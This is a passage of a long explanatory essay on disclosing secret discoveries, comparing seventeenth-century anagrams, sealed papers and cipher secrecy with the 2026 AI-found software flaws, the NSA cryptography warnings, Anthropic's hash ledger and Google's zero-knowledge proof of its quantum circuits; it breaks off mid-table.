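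The letters were good evidence of how much Newton knew in 1676, but not of what Leibniz had learned from him. Newton did not know what Collins had shown Leibniz, and Leibniz could not prove how little he had taken from what he read. A dated list of the papers, with a copy for each man, would have settled the question of access. Some of the quarrel would probably have survived, because the list could not show whether a mathematician as able as Leibniz could have guessed the rest from the series.

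Anthropic shared much more with colleagues before it published research on lattice cryptography on 30 November 2026. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the company first gave its results to the US government and outside specialists in the Cryptography Incident Review Group.

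Anthropic then published the work, a quantum attack on some kinds of lattice that would need a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists. Outside cryptographers judged the research interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Their verdict was easy to trust because other experts could read the same papers and contradict them. The attack was impractical, so Anthropic could safely show the public the whole argument soon after showing it to colleagues.

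### Telling the people who can repair a flaw

A colleague may be able to judge a finding but not reduce the danger it poses. Coordinated disclosure therefore starts with telling the people who can reduce that danger, usually with a waiting period before publication. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, these people are the project's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

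The waiting period gives maintainers time to write a fix and users time to install it. Users need that time because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for the fix and another 30 for installation. Anthropic's 135-day limit is made up of 90 days plus another 45. A deadline also discourages maintainers from ignoring a report while their users are unknowingly at risk.

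Anthropic has helped defenders in two ways. Project Glasswing's partners can use Claude Mythos Preview to examine their own private code, and they don't have to tell Anthropic about every weakness they find. Anthropic also searches open-source software with its own models and reports the flaws to maintainers. A maintainer who volunteers a few hours a week can use a finished report more easily than a powerful model.

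Anthropic (2026) publishes the results of its own searches on a dashboard. These were the counts on 2 November 2026, covering a year of work by Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
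| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a repair | 629 |

The first delay comes before anyone tells the maintainers. Six outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. They had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. Many of the rest are probably real too, although the rate could differ because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings. The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. Some were duplicates or flaws that a maintainer was unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacked the capacity to report many real ones.

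Anthropic can avoid this delay by sending findings directly to maintainers, and some ask it to. But these reports may contain false alarms, which the maintainers then have to identify, so some of the checking moves from paid security firms to people who may be working unpaid.

The second delay comes after a flaw is reported. Anthropic knew of repairs for about one in eight of the flaws it had reported, in 680 projects. There may have been other repairs it did not know about, and maintainers had had little time to deal with the newest reports. Even so, progress was slow. Known repairs amounted to 1.7 per cent of all candidates, up from under 1 per cent in April, though the two figures are only roughly comparable. Users also have to install a repair before it protects them.

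These delays make secrecy more important and harder to keep. Anthropic holds tens of thousands of findings with no known repair, and a thief who copied them would have a long list of promising targets without needing a capable model. The six firms also know about thousands of the flaws. Each maintainer learns only about their own project, which limits what any one of them could leak. But none of these precautions stops an attacker with a similar model from finding the same flaws.

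The backlog can also make the waiting period too short. Ninety days is usually enough for a maintainer who receives one report, but one who receives fifty may reach the deadline with most of the flaws unrepaired. If Anthropic publishes on time, it helps attackers, but if it waits longer, users stay exposed to anyone who has found the flaws independently. The maintainers need more people to check reports and write repairs, and more secrecy would not meet that need.

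Natural philosophers rarely had anyone comparable to tell. If Boyle's mercury had produced gold, no group could have used the recipe to protect the value of money, and nobody could have defended a city against a working version of Lana's airship. The Royal Mint came closest, because it could repair a weakness in the coinage. People clipped silver from the irregular edges of old, hammered coins and spent the coins at full value. From the 1660s the Mint struck coins by machine and marked their edges, which made clipping easy to see. The French engineer Peter Blondeau, who brought the edge-marking technique to London, kept it secret. When Newton became the Mint's warden in 1696, he swore not to reveal it.

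Someone who discovered a new way to counterfeit coins could have reported it to the Mint, which could have changed the design. Reporting it would have been a serious risk, since counterfeiting was treason and officials might have asked how he knew. A fix could also take effect slowly. People went on using and clipping the old coins until the government recalled them in 1696, more than thirty years after the Mint had found the remedy.

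### Secrets offered to a king

Some discoverers took their secrets straight to the government. On 14 March 1662, Johannes Kuffler visited the Navy Office in London to discuss a device for blowing up ships. Samuel Pepys described the meeting in his diary (Pepys Diary, *Friday 14 March 1661/62*). He and his colleagues believed the device worked, because someone had tried it in Oliver Cromwell's time, but doubted that their ships could carry it safely. Kuffler assured them that it would "appear to be of no danger at all" once he told the king his secret, which only the king and his successors could know. The officials reached no decision and agreed to discuss the device with the Duke of York, the king's brother, who commanded the navy.

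The device came from Kuffler's late father-in-law, the Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel, who had built a submarine in London in the 1620s. An editor's note of 1893, also on the Pepys Diary website, quotes a record of the family's request to the government for a trial and, if it succeeded, a reward of £10,000. The family said Drebbel had left them the secret in his will, to keep for the English crown before any other state.

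The officials wanted to know whether Kuffler's device might explode aboard their own ships, but he refused to tell them the secret that would supposedly reassure them. A trial could show that the device destroyed its target, but not that it would survive months at sea. Kuffler had a good reason to refuse, since officials who already knew the secret might have decided not to pay for it. But even if Charles II had bought the secret, some of his workmen would have had to learn at least part of it to make the explosives.

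John Wallis, the mathematician whose work had helped Newton, had a more useful secret, which was how to decipher coded letters. During the Civil War he deciphered one about the capture of Chichester in two hours. The Parliamentarians rewarded him for such work with a church living in London. Half a century later he was reading intercepted French letters for William III.

Leibniz told Wallis in a 1698 letter, quoted in *Leibniz and cryptography* (Rescher, 2012), that code-breaking was "the supreme specimen of human ingenuity." Leibniz, by then a counsellor at the court of Hanover, repeatedly asked Wallis to reveal his methods, but Wallis always refused. They stayed on good enough terms to keep writing to each other until 1701, when Probst (2018) dates their last letter.

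Wallis claimed that he had to keep his methods secret so that rival powers would not improve their codes. History News Network's *Challenge* adds that he also knew those in power would always need his skill. Whatever his private motive, his public reason was sound, because a French minister who learned that the English could read his letters could change the cipher, and England would lose the information. Coordinated disclosure would have defeated his purpose, since the people who could fix the weakness were his country's enemies. Leibniz's employer was not an enemy, but each additional court that learned the methods could have leaked them to France.

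Wallis did share some of his work. Bodleian Libraries' *John Wallis and the idea of a universal library* describes how he gave the Oxford library books of Civil War letters he had deciphered, writing that he wanted to teach others how to decrypt codes. By then those ciphers had little military value. Students could learn from the examples without a French cipher clerk finding out which current codes Wallis could read.

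A secret kept within one family is unlikely to leak but is easily lost. Wallis taught his methods only to his son and grandson, who died without passing them on. When Philip Beeley, an editor of Wallis's correspondence, asked readers of *The Times* to solve one of the French letters, Wallis was still the only person known to have read it.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

A government that learns of a weakness in a common cipher can protect its own messages or read other people's, but these aims conflict if everyone uses the same cipher. The US National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for both. In 2026, AI companies brought it findings relevant to each aim.

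*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the US government began talks in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites anonymous sources who said all three companies had complied. According to one source, Anthropic stopped in October and Google nearly stopped in November.

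The public knew little of this until 2 December, when the NSA (2026) urged the owners of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that these discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, were a significant threat. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said in a joint statement that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat." *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the faster move. British officials confirmed the next day that an undisclosed discovery existed and also saw no immediate threat.

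The warnings were compatible, because an organisation may need to start a slow replacement now even if nobody can attack its systems today. But the agencies did not name the affected algorithms, and Anthropic had published its unrelated lattice research only two days earlier. Many readers could not tell which discovery the government meant or which of their own systems were affected.

Experts looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance. In it, the agency told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods that the government does not approve for its own sensitive systems, including some that commonly protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin noted that the agency did not say anyone had broken these methods. The agency also suggested that a larger version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, could serve as a stopgap.

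Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic code of the Go programming language, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on keys and sign messages, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected this and other early reactions. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him someone had broken P-256, one of the most common of these curves. He pointed out that cryptographers, unlike most people, may use "broken" for any attack that beats the intended security, even an impractical one. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed these guesses.

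To get defenders to act, the NSA had to tell them what to replace, and attackers could read the same list. Wallis avoided this problem by saying nothing. The NSA's guidance gave experts a plausible target but left ordinary banks and hospitals unsure whether that target was the right one.

Investors had to guess as well. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Bitcoin owners had a particular reason to worry because they sign their transactions with an elliptic curve. On 3 December somebody moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets that had been inactive for nearly 17 years to newer, more secure address formats. The price moves also show why it matters who hears early, since anyone the companies or the government had briefed in November could have sold bitcoin before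 the public warning.

On Saturday 5 December the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, tried to calm people with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They explained that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the NIST post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Both promised to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. A US official told Caputo and colleagues, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

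The companies still did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They also did not say whether the attacks had only reduced a safety margin or could defeat an algorithm completely. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blamed the lack of detail for increasingly dire speculation, including fears that attackers could reach banks within days or weeks.

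There is a strong case for withholding the methods, since a description could save an attacker months of work, but a weaker one for withholding the names. If Valsorda guessed correctly, capable attackers already know where to look, and the silence mainly confuses less expert people. If he guessed wrong, the silence may still protect the real target. The government knows whether he was right, but it cannot reassure users of the other algorithms without narrowing the attackers' search.

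The missing dates may also matter later. Like Newton and Leibniz, the two companies made related discoveries separately, and someone may eventually ask which was first or whether either had help from the other. The government presumably has dated reports from both. The dates would also show how long the public waited for a warning, and the government has its own stake in that question.

### The argument over pausing the research

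The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports keeping some findings private while experts assess them and prepare repairs, but she objects to slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many people have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that neither national borders nor a handful of laboratories can contain mathematical discoveries, so slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making them.

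Goldwasser has a financial interest in the subject because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Such products usually rely on lattices, so she has a reason to welcome a reassuring interpretation of Anthropic's lattice research. Her argument about adversaries does not depend on that interpretation. The companies quoted the argument in their joint statement but did not mention that, according to Reuters' sources, both had already paused the research in question.

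She is right that a pause cannot prevent adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, but it may delay them. A spy cannot steal an attack that nobody has worked out, and a rival with weaker models may need months to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, estimates that stopping the three leading laboratories would gain between a few months and a year or two. During that time, defenders learn less about what will break, and they may find it harder to persuade others to prepare. He still supports letting the government decide, because he thinks it is best equipped to do so.

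Whether the delay is worth this drawback depends on how fast defenders can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their cryptography by the middle of 2027, within the time that Mowshowitz thinks a pause could provide. Most of the government will take much longer. In June President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. NIST has promised a faster timetable, but even a successful pause would probably end long before most organisations were ready. A short pause to let the warned companies secure themselves is therefore easier to justify than an indefinite one, and more research would help show everyone else what to replace first.

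The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian objects to how few people know the unpublished findings. He understands that those who know have sworn secrecy, and that anyone who spoke out would risk losing access to information about the most important event of their career. Academic cryptographers have mostly stayed silent about the findings. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, has issued one short statement that named no algorithms. The public therefore depends on companies with products to sell and on the NSA, which also breaks codes. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, but only people with access to classified information can answer.

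The agency's conduct so far is some evidence that it did not want to save these weaknesses for its own spying. It published its warning sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei, and urged people to abandon vulnerable cryptography. But it may soon control much more of what others learn. Reuters' sources said it was considering security clearances for sensitive work on AI and cryptography, limits on commercial users, and a rule giving the NSA a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements. An agency with a first look could use a weakness for months before telling the people exposed to it, and they would have no way to find out.

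OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when," because encryption matters so much to national security. His argument supports telling the government early, but gives much less reason for telling so few defenders. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers many websites, had a private briefing, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Valsorda, whose code many programs depend on, had to work from the public guidance.

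Soghoian proposes that the government brief outside cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, not the NSA, speak for the government. Anthropic's lattice review shows that specialists can examine a finding privately before the public sees it, although the attack in that case was harmless enough to publish. If an attack were practical, the specialists would have to keep the method secret and agree in advance on what they could discuss. They could still tell a hospital which algorithm to replace first and how soon, since the hospital could follow that advice without knowing the attack.

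## Proving that a finding exists without revealing it

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they gave outsiders no way to check the claim, either then or later. They could have published a commitment, a public token that fixes a statement now and lets others check it once its author reveals it. A good commitment is hiding (nobody can read the statement early) and binding (its author cannot change it afterwards). Seventeenth-century natural philosophers made commitments from scrambled letters and sealed papers. Cryptographers now have much better ones and can also prove some facts about a secret without revealing it.

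### Galileo's scrambled letters

In July 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Saturn seemed to have a smaller companion on each side. According to MathPages' *Galileo's Anagrams and the Moons of Mars*, he wanted priority but was not yet ready to reveal what he had found. He sent the astronomer Johannes Kepler and several others a string of 37 letters:

smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras

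Rearranged, the letters spell *altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, "I have observed that the highest planet is threefold." Latin writers treated u and v as one letter. The "highest planet" was Saturn, the most distant one then known.

Kepler liked puzzles and worked hard on Galileo's anagram. He arrived at *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, a greeting to the twin children of Mars, and concluded that Galileo had found two Martian moons. His Latin was doubtful, but he had used each of Galileo's 37 letters exactly once. The physicist Chad Orzel points out that the solution suited one of Kepler's favourite ideas. Earth had one moon and Galileo had just found four around Jupiter, so two for Mars would complete a doubling series.

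The anagram hid the discovery well, since Kepler, one of the best astronomers in Europe, could not solve it. But it did little to commit Galileo to a particular claim. If someone else had found moons around Mars that autumn, Galileo could have adopted Kepler's mistaken solution and claimed to have found them first. Mars does have two moons, which astronomers first saw in 1877.

In December 1610, Galileo announced his next discovery in an anagram that was itself a readable Latin sentence, with two letters left over. It was *Haec immatura a me iam frustra leguntur o.y.*, or roughly "I am now reading these unripe things in vain." Rutgers' *Galileo Galilei's Anagram* gives the solution he supplied a few weeks later, *Cynthiae figuras aemulatur mater amorum*, "the mother of love imitates the shape of Cynthia." He meant that Venus goes through phases as the moon does. Kepler tried to solve this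 one too. Italian Journal's *Men Who “See” Stars* reports that his solution described a red spot on Jupiter, which astronomers later discovered.

An honest commitment can still record an error, as Galileo's Saturn anagram did. When he revealed its meaning in November, it showed that he had believed in July that Saturn had two companions. These were actually the two ends of a ring that his telescope could not show clearly.

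Huygens also used an anagram when he discovered Titan, Saturn's largest moon, in 1655. KNAW's *Huygens and Titan, Saturn’s moon* describes how he announced it with a line of Ovid about bringing distant stars closer to our eyes, followed by a string of spare letters. In March 1656 he revealed the solution, which said that Saturn's moon goes round it in 16 days and 4 hours. At the same time he gave his explanation of Saturn's shape in a new anagram, and he did not reveal that the explanation was a ring until 1659.

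All of these coded reports protected priority, and findings such as the shape of Saturn posed no danger to the public. *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, published by the British Society for the History of Mathematics, explains that discoverers mostly used anagrams when they needed time to perfect a finding. It cites Biagioli's view that a printed anagram was "a claim of having a claim." It also mentions an exception, the friar Roger Bacon, who four centuries earlier used anagrams to conceal dangerous knowledge such as a recipe for gunpowder. But Bacon expected educated readers to understand him, so at best he hid the recipe from everyone else.

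### Fourteen letters from Hooke

Hooke had come to distrust the Royal Society's register of discoveries, so he made a register of his own. At the end of the 1675 book in which he gave his side of the watch dispute, he listed ten inventions that he intended to publish, and put some of them in anagrams. One came under the heading of the true theory of "Elasticity or Springiness." In modern spelling, its letters are:

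ceiiinosssttuv

In 1678 Hooke explained that the letters of his anagram stood for *ut tensio sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force." If a weight stretches a spring by one inch, twice the weight stretches it by two. Engineers still use this rule, now called Hooke's law.

We can calculate how well the letters hid it. Fourteen different letters have 14! possible orders, which is 14 × 13 × 12 and so on down to 1. But Hooke's sentence has three i's, three s's and two t's, and swapping identical letters changes nothing, so the number of distinct arrangements is:

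14! / (3! × 3! × 2!) = 1,210,809,600

Someone who tried one arrangement per second, day and night, would need about 38 years. A computer that tried ten million per second would need two minutes, and could pick out the arrangements that consist of Latin words. Hooke's printer used u for v, which halves both times.

Even in 1675, guessing was a quicker way to solve Hooke's anagram. His heading gave away the subject, so a reader who suspected the law could write it in Latin, sort the letters and see whether they matched the anagram.

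The anagram also did little to hold its author to one claim, and better technology has not changed that. Hooke's fourteen letters also spell *sonitus vici est*, "it is the noise of the village." Hooke would have gained little by claiming this as his finding, but a longer anagram gives a dishonest author many more sentences to choose from. Adding letters makes an anagram harder to read but easier to reinterpret, so changing its length improves one weakness only by worsening the other.

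In 1668 John Wallis, the mathematician who broke ciphers for the English government, called for an international standard so that nobody could give a cipher a meaning its author had not intended. According to BSHM, Huygens had already suggested that an anagram should be in Latin or English, have no more than sixty letters, and be witnessed by the Royal Society. A limit on length would have left a cheat with fewer alternative readings, but sixty letters still allow many.

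Small mistakes also made these commitments less binding. In 1691 the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli published a coded solution to the problem of how an elastic beam bends. He had replaced each letter with one further along the alphabet, using three different shifts in turn. When he printed the key three years later, the decoded text had one letter missing and two wrong. The intended sentence is clear enough that nobody suspects Bernoulli of cheating, but a reader who has to correct a coded text before it matches the statement is trusting the author a little.

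Newton's anagram for Leibniz had a different fault, because it described the problem his method solved but not the method. As he explained in his *Principia* in 1687, it meant that, given an equation involving any number of changing quantities, one could find their rates of change, and the reverse. Even if the anagram had allowed only one reading, it would have shown only that Newton had set himself the problem by 1676. He had to rely on his manuscripts and his other letters to show that he could solve it. A laboratory that hashes only the title of a finding would make the same mistake.

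A commitment is also useless unless its author opens it. Hooke never revealed the solution to one anagram in the same list, which hid his rule that an arch should stand in the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down. Architects could have used this rule, but it stayed hidden for decades, and Hooke never published his analysis.

### Sealed papers and witnesses

A sealed paper avoids the ambiguity of anagrams because its author can write the whole finding in plain words. In October 1680 Boyle gave the secretaries of the Royal Society a sealed account of how to make phosphorus, a substance that glows in the dark and catches fire easily. A German chemist, Johann Daniel Kraft, had shown him some in 1677 but told him little about how to make it. Boyle worked out a process that started from urine. The secretaries opened the paper after he died in 1691, and the *Transactions* printed it.

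The document shows the method Boyle had in 1680 and, unlike an anagram, has no letters to rearrange. But Boyle had to rely on the secretaries to keep the method secret and the document unchanged. A curious secretary could have opened the paper and resealed it, and a friendly one could have let Boyle replace it with a better version. Hooke, who distrusted the Society's officers, had good reason to prefer an anagram in a printed book, because hundreds of people could own copies and no secretary could alter them all or change their date.

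Huygens combined the two methods. In 1690 Leibniz invited mathematicians to find the curve of a chain hanging from its two ends. Huygens sent him a solution in which he had replaced most words with their first letters, in the correct order. He deliberately made the cipher easy for someone who already knew the answer. Leibniz read it immediately and pointed out that one sign differed from his own result.

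Huygens repeatedly asked for Leibniz's solution in cipher, but Leibniz never sent one. Huygens thought they had to exchange ciphers before either revealed anything, because otherwise whoever explained first could suspect the other of copying. In March 1691 he noticed a slip of the pen in his own cipher and sent a corrected version. He also gave a copy to a friend, Henri Basnage de Beauval, who could testify if there was a dispute. That May he sent Leibniz the full solution in a sealed envelope, to pass on to the journal publishing the results.

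Leibniz and De Beauval were unlikely to conspire against Huygens, so leaving evidence with both was safer than relying on one secretary. Biagioli notes that discoverers liked to send anagrams to important people who lived far apart, which gave them the same protection.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same hash. If someone changes even one letter, the hash becomes completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a hash to the text. A laboratory can use this to commit to a finding:

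1. It writes down the finding in full, including the method.
2. It generates a long random number and adds it to the text.
3. It computes the hash of the text and number together.
4. It publishes the hash where other people will keep dated copies.
5. When the secrecy ends, it releases the text and the number. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare the two.

The binding is very strong. With SHA-256, a common hash function, a cheat would need about 2^128 attempts to find two texts with the same hash, far more than any computer could make. But hash functions can weaken with age. In 2017 researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A laboratory that expects to keep a secret for decades needs to choose its function carefully.

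The random number prevents an attacker from uncovering the finding by testing likely guesses. Suppose a company wants to commit to the name of an algorithm it has broken. If it hashes only the name, an attacker can hash the fifty most widely used algorithms and see which one matches, just as a suspicious reader could have tested a guess about Hooke's springs. If the company hashes the name together with a random 256-bit number, the attacker must also guess which of 2^256 possible numbers it used. The company must store the number safely, because nobody can check the commitment without it.

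A hash doesn't show whether the text is true. A forecaster can also cheat by committing to two opposite predictions and later revealing only the one that came true. People can catch this if every hash goes on a public list and stays there even if its text is never revealed.

### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic keeps such a list as part of its programme for reporting software flaws. On 2 November 2026 its ledger held 7,349 hashes, made with a function called SHA-3-512. The company releases information about each flaw in three steps:

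| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the report's status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the waiting period ends | Also the project, the type of flaw, an identifier and usually the full document |

The order makes sense because attackers could use a project's name to narrow their search, while a severity rating alone is of little help to them.

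Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of the document used to compute each hash: the title, the location of the flaw in the code, a technical description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a separate hash of the demonstration program. The list does not include a random number. Anyone who later downloads the document can recompute its hash.

This is probably safe for a full report, since an attacker would have to guess every word of the description and the exact times. The identifier also ends in eight characters that look random. But Anthropic leaves some fields empty when the information is missing, and a sparse entry is easier to guess. Adding a random number would be easy and would remove the doubt.

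The dates are a more serious weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. If an entry dated March first appears in August, outsiders can be sure only that the hash existed by August. Readers could tell from Hooke's book that he had the anagram by 1675, without relying on his diary.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* stated that the company published each hash "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has followed the ledger since it appeared on 22 May. About three months after that date, he found that it had received only two bulk updates (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). He also warned that the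 date Anthropic gave for revealing a finding did not match the day the details appeared.

A trustworthy date matters when someone else finds the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. A date could show that Anthropic had found a flaw before the repair and had not just read about it. The company could get one by hashing the whole ledger every day and printing the hash in a newspaper, or by having an independent service sign and date it.

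The ledger is better at preventing the two-predictions trick. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, and it marks withdrawn entries so that readers can count them. Garrity found 245 withdrawn entries and 202 flaws marked as fixed, which made him doubt the company's claim that over 90 per cent of its reviewed findings were real. But a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws entries when the flaw was already known or when it edits the details, which changes the hash.

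The hashes also preserve early severity ratings that the company might later regret. Each document records how severe Claude and the outside firm thought the flaw was when Anthropic computed the hash. If the firm changes its mind, the public page shows both ratings. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own software, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about Claude's severity ratings.

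Publishing a hash of a finding does not force its author to reveal the finding later. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) counted ten findings in June that were still undisclosed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. The company's policy allows extensions, so these delays may have been legitimate. The ledger also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which leaves out most of its candidates. If someone else publishes one of the omitted flaws first, Anthropic will have no public evidence that it already knew about it.

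### From mathematical duels to zero-knowledge proofs

To make people believe a secret discovery now, and not only verify its date later, a discoverer has to show that it works. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians did this in public contests. In the most famous one, in 1535, Niccolò Tartaglia faced Antonio Maria Fior, who had learned a secret method for solving one type of cubic equation (an equation containing the cube of an unknown number). Each man set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia discovered his own method shortly before the deadline and solved all of Fior's problems within hours, while Fior did badly on Tartaglia's.

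Such a contest worked because solutions are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can confirm that 2 solves x³ + 6x = 20, since 8 + 12 = 20, without knowing how the winner found it. And because an opponent chose the problems, the winner could not have prepared the answers in advance. But the answers could reveal part of the method. The exact solution of a cubic often contains square roots and cube roots, and a clever rival who saw enough solutions might work out the formula.

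A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a claim is true without revealing anything else about the evidence. Goldwasser, who later objected to slowing cryptographic research, introduced the idea with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in 1985. On 31 March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a better quantum attack on elliptic curves. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had never before seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way, and compared it to the old duels between mathematicians over solving polynomial equations.

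### Google's secret circuits

The owner of a bitcoin has a secret number, and a computer multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by that number to get the public key. Ordinary computers can do this quickly but cannot feasibly reverse it. A large quantum computer could reverse it using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. No such computer exists yet, so defenders need to know how large it would have to be.

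Google's researchers had designed two new quantum circuits, which are lists of operations for a quantum computer. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives upper limits on what each circuit needs for a full attack on a 256-bit curve. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of quantum memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. The other needs fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Google estimated that either could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate.

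The company had published its circuits for attacking RSA in full, but it consulted the US government and withheld the new ones. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company still published its estimates of the computing resources they require. People who overestimate how large a quantum computer must be to break their cryptography may put off replacing it. But an alarming estimate published without evidence could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so the researchers needed a way to support theirs without revealing the circuits.

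They built the proof around the most expensive step of the attack, which is adding two points on the curve. The attack repeats this step many times, and the rest is well known. They wrote a program that tests a secret circuit as follows:

1. The program computes the circuit's SHA-256 hash and makes it public.
2. It uses the circuit itself to generate 9,024 pseudo-random pairs of points.
3. It simulates the circuit on all of these inputs and checks every answer.
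4. It counts the gates and qubits and stops with an error if the circuit exceeds the stated limits.

Google ran this program inside SP1, a system that produces a short mathematical proof that a program ran correctly on a hidden input. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the circuit.

The second step does the job of the opponent in a duel by preventing Google from choosing its own tests. If Google had chosen the inputs freely, it could have designed a circuit that worked only on those. Because the inputs depend on every detail of the circuit, any change to the circuit produces a new set of tests. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1 per cent of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9024 chance of passing all 9,024 tests, or about 1 in 2^130. The chance has to be this small because a cheat could keep altering a bad circuit in private until one version passed.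 A circuit that is right 99 per cent of the time is good enough, since its errors would make the attack fail at most about 1 per cent of the time.

The proof gives limits for one addition, and simple arithmetic leads from there to the full attack. The circuit with fewer qubits uses at most 2.7 million gates and 1,175 logical qubits. The attack needs 28 additions, each with table lookups that cost another 3 × 2^16 = 196,608 gates:

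28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates

It also needs 16 more qubits, for a total of 1,191. Both totals are below the announced limits of 90 million gates and 1,200 qubits. The other circuit uses at most 2.1 million gates and 1,425 qubits, and the same calculation gives about 64 million gates and 1,441 qubits.

A hash alone could not have shown any of this, because Google could have hashed an empty file. A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that the company had done little more than hash something nobody could see. Craig Gidney, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the proof also shows that the hash came from a circuit that passed the tests, and the reader withdrew the objection.

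The proof still leaves much to trust or judgement. It covers the logical circuits, but the estimates of 500,000 physical qubits and a running time of minutes depend on assumptions about future hardware. It also reveals two features of the design, although Babbush and colleagues argue that both were already common in earlier work. The proof system itself relies on elliptic curves, so somebody with a large enough quantum computer could forge the proof. That is not a problem while such computers do not exist, but the proof will become worthless as evidence around the time they do.

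Google has also changed the published hashes once. The first version of the paper gave hashes of a processed form of the circuit files, while the second gives hashes of the files themselves. The researchers say the circuits are identical and have kept the old code available, so anyone can check both sets of hashes if Google ever releases the circuits. Until then, outsiders have to trust the company that only the hashing method changed.

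The larger leak was the news that such circuits were possible. Aaronson doubted the secrecy would help much, because other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed. Outside researchers did later reproduce Google's circuits.

### A forged proof that looked better

About two weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that seemed to beat Google's on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* compares the limits for one addition:

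| Limit | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits |
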